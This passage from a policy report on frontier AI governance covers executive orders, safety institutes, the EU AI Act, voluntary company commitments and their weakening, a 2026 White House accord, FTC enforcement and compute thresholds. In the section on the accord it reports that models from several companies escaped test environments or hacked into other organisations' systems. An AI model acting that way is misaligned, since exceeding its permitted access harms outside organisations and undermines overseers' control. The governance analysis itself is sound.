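That seems an exaggerated description of section 4.2, since answering questions every quarter is not much of a burden for a handful of very rich companies. A fairer complaint would be that the order was a first step towards heavier regulation and that it bypassed Congress. Because it bypassed Congress, another president could cancel it with a signature, and the first American reporting duties for frontier developers lasted less than fifteen months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling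 Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, when Trump returned to the subject in 2026 with Order 14409, some of the tasks resembled those of 14110, but oversight of the models was to be voluntary.

### Bletchley, the safety institutes and the deal in Brussels

The British summit opened at Bletchley Park two days after Biden signed his executive order. Its main product was a declaration by 28 countries and the European Union. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) notably lists both the United States and China. The signatories agreed that the most capable models carry "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Like the July paper, they reasoned that people do not fully understand what these models can do and so find it hard to predict.

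The declaration uses soft language about what to do. Governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be transparent about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities. Developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but no clause makes this a duty. Under the joint agenda, governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and would each develop their own policies, which the declaration explicitly acknowledges might differ. The declaration was not binding, and the same signatories were unlikely to agree to a binding text in 2023. The summit did lead to further work, including the international scientific report that Bengio chairs, whose second edition appeared in February 2026.

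Governments also created a new type of public body. In November 2023, Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of the same name within the Commerce Department. These were the first two, and Stanford HAI lists others that governments pledged in May 2024. The institutes were meant to give governments their own staff who could test advanced models and judge what developers told them. Neither the British nor the American institute began with a legal right to see unreleased models, so access depended on the developers' consent.

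Accounts differ on where the American institute came from. Bloomberg Government reported that Biden's order prompted its creation. *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, from the Conference Board, a business research group, said the institute was created separately, with its own legal foundation, and called its future unclear. The institute outlived the order, which supports the second account, at least on the law. The Trump administration kept it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Britain had by then renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Both governments were shifting their emphasis from general safety towards national security.

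The European Union was the only Western power to end 2023 with an agreement on binding law for frontier AI models. In June the European Parliament had voted to add duties for foundation models to the Commission's draft, which regulated AI according to its use. In November France, Germany and Italy resisted, arguing for codes of conduct instead of statutory duties, partly out of concern for European start-ups. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. The compromise kept the use-based rules and added documentation duties for most general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It set heavier duties, including evaluation and incident reporting, for the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". The political deal itself did not bind companies. The Act became law in 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, as Stanford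 HAI records, more than two and a half years after the release of ChatGPT.

### Were governments late?

People who call the government response belated can point to much evidence that was public well before 2023. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019 because it feared misuse. In February of that year, Nvidia released a model that generates realistic faces, and by the end of the year investigators had found fake social media accounts using such faces. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that one model could do many tasks it hadn't been specifically trained to do. These cases showed several of the problems that Anderljung and colleagues describe. Governments could have hired a few dozen people to track where the technology was going, at trivial cost, but almost none did.

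The defence of slow lawmaking is that early rules would have fitted the wrong technology, and the EU's own draft is a good example. If the EU had passed the 2021 text quickly, Europe would have had a comprehensive AI law with no rules for the most capable models. The slow procedure gave the Parliament time to add them. Rules written in 2023 have also become dated. The American order and the European Act both used training compute to identify dangerous models, but Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

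Other critics distrusted the alarm of 2023 itself. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said publicly that October that large companies were promoting fears of catastrophe to obtain rules that would hurt smaller and open competitors. Meta had its own interest in the matter because it published its models' weights. Others objected that talk of extinction drew attention from harms that AI was already doing, such as discrimination. The suspicion about large companies' motives is reasonable on its face, because compliance costs weigh more on small firms, as the July paper acknowledges, and several employees of companies that licences might have protected helped write that paper.

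But the companies' behaviour does not fit the theory well. OpenAI, whose chief executive asked senators for regulation, had also lobbied EU officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk, *Time* magazine reported in June 2023. The lobbying figures are inconclusive too. Technology firms supplied about 20 percent of the AI lobbyists that Public Citizen counted in 2023, more than any other industry, but the count does not show what they lobbied for. Industry's share of witnesses at congressional AI hearings was 27 percent in the Congress of 2023–24, slightly less than in the previous one, according to Stanford HAI. It rose to 37 percent afterwards, when federal policy was turning towards deregulation.

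Another argument is that industry gains more from delay than from alarm. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticized the demand that regulators wait for firm evidence of harm. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had called for policy based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed a safety bill in 2024. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until people understood how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that estimates of the risk from human-level AI mean nothing without past data to calibrate them. Casper and colleagues reply that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used the same language to delay regulation until long after it was due. They print three unattributed quotations on the need for more evidence, taken from 1965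 testimony on smoking, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter by members of Congress about the Californian bill, and invite readers to match each to its source.

The trick is effective, but the parallel with tobacco is loose. By 1965 the evidence that smoking causes cancer was strong, and the industry was denying it. In 2023 even advocates of frontier regulation accepted that the models on sale did not seem to have the capabilities they feared, so words that were evasive about tobacco could be accurate about AI. The paper is stronger on why evidence is scarce. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company patched it and never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could not study the failure. If companies control the evidence and regulators may not act without it, regulators can end up waiting more or less forever.

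Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects comes slowly. Acting early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. An earlier edition of their report, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), gave a stronger warning that if capabilities leap, waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk at all. The California report, which Newsom commissioned after his veto, concluded that policy and evidence need not come in a fixed order, since well-designed policy can help produce evidence sooner.

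How bad the dilemma is depends on whether dangerous capabilities come with warning, which is still an open question. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that they mostly do. It accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but also that waiting for conclusive proof is not viable where the harm would be severe. It proposes postponing work on some risks, arguing that people should see most dangers coming because capability does not usually jump when the inputs grow steadily. This approach requires safety and security research to speed up along with everything else. Anderljung and colleagues were less confident about the warning. They thought a particular skill might appear suddenly, or go unnoticed in a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

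On either view, governments need to monitor AI development, and they can fairly be criticised for starting late. Nobody in 2020 could have written good safety standards for the models of 2023, but governments could have required the developers of the largest models to identify themselves, explain how they protected the weights and report what their tests had found. Those requirements would have suited GPT-3 about as well as GPT-4, and they didn't depend on any opinion about extinction. Casper and colleagues want regulation in roughly this order, starting with rules that produce information. Their opponents are closer to them than the polemics suggest. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whom they criticise sharply for undisclosed industry ties, reserve the high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy and favour a registry and incident reporting. The two groups disagree largely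 over whether a government should make any of this compulsory. In 2023 only the US government claimed the power to do so for frontier developers in particular, and until Biden signed his executive order in October, US officials knew mostly what the companies had chosen to tell them.

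## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

Three times since 2023, governments have gathered the leading AI companies, agreed a short text with them and announced it as the companies' own promise. No statute backed any of these texts, so other pressures had to hold the companies to them. The main one is the risk to a company's reputation if journalists, researchers or its own staff point out that it has broken its word. Governments also buy a lot of software and can favour suppliers that keep their promises. A consumer-protection agency may be able to act if a company's public claims about its conduct are false.

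Government purchasing doesn't always encourage companies to be cautious. Anthropic forfeited a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly scorecard of AI companies.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises two months after the White House announced its previous measures on responsible AI, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The full text, in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), lists eight commitments. The companies promised to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models, share information about dangers with one another and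 with governments, protect unreleased weights, and reward people who report vulnerabilities. They also promised to make AI-generated audio and images identifiable, publish what each major new model can and cannot do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of the commitments are easy to check, such as the promise to publish a report on each significant new model. Others commit a company to very little, such as the promises to "work toward" sharing information and to "prioritize" research on societal risks. Promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than the industry's current frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. They therefore covered no model on sale in July 2023, and would not have covered a new one that only matched GPT-4. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed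 the test to models more powerful than the company's own best.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action", and Biden's executive order followed that October. Trump revoked the order in 2025, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

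In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed how well the 16 signatories kept their word. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, then searched for documents each company had published before the end of 2024 showing that it had met each indicator. Two of the researchers scored all 480 cases separately, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

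The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80. Apple, which had joined a year after the first group, came last with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish much, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some of the high scores are also too generous. Labelling of audio and images scored 92 percent, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. All 16 companies reported what their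 models could do, but they would surely have done that anyway to sell them. The study is therefore fair evidence of what the companies disclosed, but much weaker evidence of what the commitments changed. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, since the White House set up no way to monitor them, and recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they have done.

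### Seoul and the safety framework

In May 2024, at the Seoul summit that followed the one at Bletchley, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were more demanding than the previous set. The list in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes most of the leading American AI companies, along with Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

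Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a set of if-then rules that a company writes for itself before it knows what its next model will be able to do. It states which dangers the company will watch for, the threshold at which each would become intolerable, how the company will test for that threshold, and what it will do if a model reaches it. Writing the rules in advance lets the company decide while no product launch depends on the answer. Under the Seoul text, a company that can't bring the risk below its own threshold commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies choose the thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate".

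OpenAI has recently had to apply its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has two danger levels. A model has High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical capability if it could create new ones. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who can overrule it.

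In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the upper level, Critical, for cyber capability. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. This is roughly how a framework should work, because OpenAI treated doubt as enough to trigger the rule and told the public within a day. But OpenAI had also defined Critical and run the tests, and the framework lets it judge for itself whether its safeguards are good enough.

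Twelve companies published frameworks after Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Yet under the Seoul text, people should be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. In the summer of 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging two signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), to publish a full framework.

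### How companies rewrote their promises

OpenAI's current framework is looser than its earlier one. The company had previously said it would release no model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that from April 2025 it would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework and into its ordinary usage rules. The change to "high risk" is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. The clause about rivals matters more, because the Seoul text has no exception for what competitors do.

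Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the policy's central promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy, the model for many later frameworks, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic attributed the decision to drop this promise to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead provides for a roadmap of safety goals, risk reports and outside review, and has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite reinforced what had worked and made the company's decisions more transparent. The company had revised the policy four more times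 by 8 July, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect.

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider such commitments worthless, and asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. The defence is that pausing alone might not have made anyone safer if less careful developers had taken the lead. That argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and took credit for it.

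The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", as quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the most detailed study of these rewrites. It traces 710 individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Among existing commitments that changed in substance, 75 percent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added. If these additions count as tightening, the changes that tightened frameworks slightly outnumber those that loosened them. However, a third of the additions came from a single revision by Meta. The count also gives every change equal weight, although a new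 duty to write a report hardly makes up for the loss of a promise to pause.

Zhu found that readers could not fully learn about 64 percent of the changes from the company's own announcement or changelog. The share falls to 30 percent if a vague mention of the type of commitment counts as disclosure. On the stricter count, it was 70 percent for weakenings and 52 percent for strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI "substantially accelerating" research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rates. A later version compared the acceleration only with "historical rates", and the announcement described the levels as "sharpened". xAI published no account of four revisions, although it had agreed at Seoul to explain changes in its approach publicly. Claude models did much of Zhu's coding of the changes, and no second person checked it independently. The models' classifications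 often differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64 percent figure is less certain than it looks. They were much more consistent on whether a change was a weakening.

The institute's own grades need a different kind of caution, because they measure companies against what its experts want, which is much more than the companies promised. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers chose how to weight the indicators and could not verify what the companies told them. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now. OpenAI's C is consistent with its 83 percent score from Wang and colleagues,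 since the promises of 2023 were fairly easy to keep.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration turned to voluntary promises of its own. During the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that developers of frontier models should set up:

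1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
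4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Hindustan Times reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign. Both their companies had signed commitments in 2023 and at Seoul.

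This arrangement resembles financial auditing, and it fills a gap in the earlier texts, which said little about who inside a company must act on bad news. But it lacks nearly everything needed to compare one company's audit with another's. Business Standard pointed out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a test method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the text does not define who is qualified to audit or what independence means, so a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai's own firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection holds regardless. The four layers send the findings to the company's board, with no promise to publish them. They also include no danger level at which a company would hold a model back, which makes the Accord weaker than Seoul on that point.

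There is also no penalty for breaking the Accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Reputational pressure is weak when the public can't see the results or the terms. ARI (2026) and other advocates had raised a similar problem three weeks earlier, when they asked Trump to publish the framework for a separate voluntary federal review of new models.

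### Could a broken promise count as deception?

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to enforce voluntary commitments because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its usual test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their choices. The FTC has applied this test for years to companies that broke their own privacy policies, and a safety framework is similar in some ways to a privacy policy.

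An FTC case would depend heavily on how the promise was worded. A company that says an independent auditor checks its controls when it has hired no auditor has made a false statement of fact, but a claim to have "robust" controls is much harder to disprove. A company that openly drops a promise is probably safe too, since Anthropic could hardly have deceived anyone about its pause commitment after announcing that it had dropped it. Changes that companies left out of their announcements are a more promising target, although anyone could usually read the new text. The FTC would also have to show that safety promises affect what customers buy, which seems plausible for a bank choosing a supplier but less so for someone who wants help with an essay. Even a successful first case usually ends in an order to change behavior, with fines only if the company breaks the order.

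The day after the Accord, a senior FTC official confirmed a broad investigation of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over possible deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A person with knowledge of the inquiry, cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, said the agency plans to demand documents and seek testimony from top executives, and expected it to examine harm from AI systems that escape control. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has also talked about companies' liability for what their products do. An investigation focused on product harm might never examine the safety pledges, and the idea that breaking a pledge counts as deception remains untested.

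If the FTC won such a case, companies might become less willing to make precise commitments. A company with a precise framework would face a legal risk that a company with no framework avoids, so its lawyers would presumably advise vaguer language.

### Speed against staying power

The best argument for voluntary terms is that governments can get them quickly. The European Union took more than four years to go from a draft AI Act to duties on general-purpose models, whereas the Accord came within three months of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had hacked another company. Companies can also update their promises without waiting for a legislature. Google DeepMind, for example, has added manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models to its framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary terms let companies try different methods and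 work across countries with different legal systems. Some of those methods have lasted, since lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later based legal requirements on the companies' frameworks. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate document for those requirements and says that some practices in its own framework go beyond them.

But such terms bind only the companies that accept them. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the first signatories at Seoul, and neither has published a framework. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories as failing on four of six dimensions of governance and strained on the other two. One reason it gives is that safety costs money, so when one laboratory lowers its standards, the others come under pressure to follow.

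That pressure is greatest on the most important promise, the promise to pause. Publishing a report or running a bug bounty costs a large company little, whatever its rivals do. A company that paused could lose its lead, and the pause would do little for safety if everyone else carried on. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said in 2026 that they would support slowing down or pausing, but the Future of Life Institute points out that each would do so only if well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Anthropic cited the lack of regulation as one of its two reasons for abandoning its own pause commitment. If that was sincere, Anthropic might have kept the commitment had a law placed the same burden on its competitors.

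## Deciding which models the rules cover

A law on frontier AI has to specify which models and companies it covers, and the word "frontier" is too loosely defined to settle this. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists the definitions in use and finds no agreement among them. Some compare a model with the most advanced ones available, some require that it could seriously endanger the public, and some go by the compute used to train it. A few people regard the term as hype. Developers need to know whether a rule will apply before they spend money on a model, and regulators need to be able to show that it does.

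Lawmakers therefore use thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a threshold as a simple rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. Lawmakers care about how dangerous a model is, but they need a quantity that somebody can measure, and nearly all of them have compromised on training compute.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

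*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for basing rules on compute. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need buildings full of chips and a great deal of power. Governments can restrict who buys the chips. Compute can be expressed as a number, unlike a model's skill at deception or its knowledge of virology. It also roughly tracks capability, since larger models trained on more data have generally been better at most things.

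Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves most of the industry alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Developers must also reserve the chips in advance, so they can work out the total before training starts. For a standard language model the approximation is:

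compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

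6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Austria's regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That figure is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25, but well under the 10^26 that Biden's order used and California's law now uses. So EU law presumes that this model poses a systemic risk, while California's law doesn't classify it as a frontier model.

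A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At half the peak speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

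That model would count as general-purpose in the EU. As a guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A chess or weather model doesn't qualify, however much compute its training took. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold, which may be before training begins. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, so a training run reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used more than 10^25.

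A developer may try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. It can't use its safeguards as evidence, because the Commission treats those as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

Nobody has derived 10^25 or 10^26 from a theory of when models become dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals on international AI agreements, four of which would make training illegal above a set amount of compute. The lowest of these limits is 10^24 and the highest is 10^27, so people who agree that a ban is needed still differ by a factor of a thousand on where to set it.

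### How the measure fails

The compute needed for a given ability falls every year because developers find better training methods and choose better data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024. At that rate, the compute needed to match it would halve four and a half times in three years, a reduction by a factor of about 23. A developer could then match the model in July 2027 with about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the EU line. If the compute halved only every 14 months, the figure would be 6.4 × 10^24, which is still under the line.

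The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that cost $1,000 would cost less than 50 cents three years later. The estimate covers the cost of running models, not of training them. Cheaper chips explain some of the fall, but some of it comes from small models doing what only large ones could do before, and small models also take less compute to train.

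How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. The AI Act defines the capabilities it targets as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the European Commission expects that level to rise. On this definition, it doesn't matter if a 2027 model as good as Llama 3.1 falls below the threshold, because by then it will be mediocre. But if the threshold is meant to catch models that could help someone make a weapon, it does matter, because that help is just as useful after better models appear. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* favours a threshold that rises over time so that it covers only a few systems. This keeps the burden small, but it also releases models from scrutiny without anyone having shown that they are safe.

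A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, a 64-fold increase in three years. If that continues, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP will cover more and more models far from the frontier while missing efficient ones closer to it.

Distillation makes the second problem worse. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability for a fraction of the compute. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If a teacher with 400 billion parameters generated a tenth of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that adds 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to about a quarter of the EU threshold. The teacher's own training may have taken fifteen times that total,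 but the Commission does not count it. There is a case for leaving it out, since otherwise almost any small model with a large teacher would count as a large model. But leaving it out means that a student can have much of a regulated model's ability and still fall outside the rules.

A model's abilities also rise with the compute it uses when answering, which lets it reason at greater length or attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it does extra work when answering. Neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's attached any duty to this kind of compute. Including it would be awkward because customers decide how much of it to buy after the model is released.

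### Disputes over how to count

The formula works well for the first stage of training, in which a model processes text once, but poorly for the later stages. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. Much of the compute goes into producing attempts, some of which the developer throws away. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy goes wrong, because other uses of compute have since become more important.

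The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the work of generating all 100. But it may leave out:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text;
- evaluations and red-teaming;
- failed experiments whose results the developer discards, even if its staff learned from them;
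- auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

These distinctions are sensible in principle but hard to apply. A developer may run an experiment, a test and part of a training run on the same cluster in one week, and the developer decides how to classify each.

Even the number of parameters can be ambiguous. Many current models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula should count only the parameters in use, because the idle ones do no arithmetic, and it then gives 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU threshold. Someone who used the total parameter count would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was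 at six times the threshold.

Regulators have little means of catching developers who misreport their compute, whether by mistake or on purpose. Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report.

### Who answers for a modified model

Most businesses that work with AI models adapt someone else's. If every adaptation created a new model with a new provider, thousands of firms would have to write technical documentation for systems they barely changed. But if no adaptation counted as a new model, a company could heavily retrain an existing one and have no obligations as a provider. The Commission treats whoever modifies a model as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute of the original training. If they can't find out or estimate the original figure, they use a third of the relevant threshold,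 or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model.

The test applies only to those other than the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, points out that nothing the original developer does to its model after the main training run creates a new one. The developer's duties to assess and reduce risks therefore continue without restarting. For customers who fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers, the Commission would look at who controls the weights.

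A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU threshold for systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and a spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* defended exempting firms that make small changes. That is reasonable for a company that teaches a model its product catalogue. But removing a model's refusals also takes very little compute, and it may change the danger more than months of further training. The person who does it falls far below the one-third threshold, and the original developer may have no control over a downloaded copy.

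The Commission uses the compute test only as an indication of whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In principle, it could assess the change directly. *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission's research arm has explored how to do this. One proposal is to use tests of a model's behaviour to judge when it has changed enough to count as new.

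### Other ways to decide who is covered

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | EU, 10^25 FLOP; California, 10^26 | Very large training runs, before they finish | Efficient and distilled models; compute spent answering |
| Training cost | California's vetoed SB 1047, $100 million | Expensive runs on any hardware | Cheap models with the same abilities |
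| Revenue | California, $500 million a year, on top of compute | Firms that can afford to comply | Well-funded start-ups with few sales |
| The whole company | Audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Internal use, and many models under one roof | Small developers and people who modify open-weight models |
| Measured capability | Classified US cyber benchmark, 2026 | Dangerous models of any size | Dangers that nobody tests for |

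Training cost tracks compute closely but not exactly. If the chip in the Commission's example runs at half its peak speed and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours and costs about $112 million. At that price, SB 1047's $100 million threshold was close to the 10^26 FLOP one. As chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more compute, so the amount of compute needed to reach the threshold rises without any change to the law. Whether that is good again depends on whether the rules are meant to cover the frontier or a fixed level of danger. A cost threshold also invites disputes over what to count, such as whether to include abandoned runs, or how to value chips that a cloud company supplies at a discount to a laboratory it part-owns.

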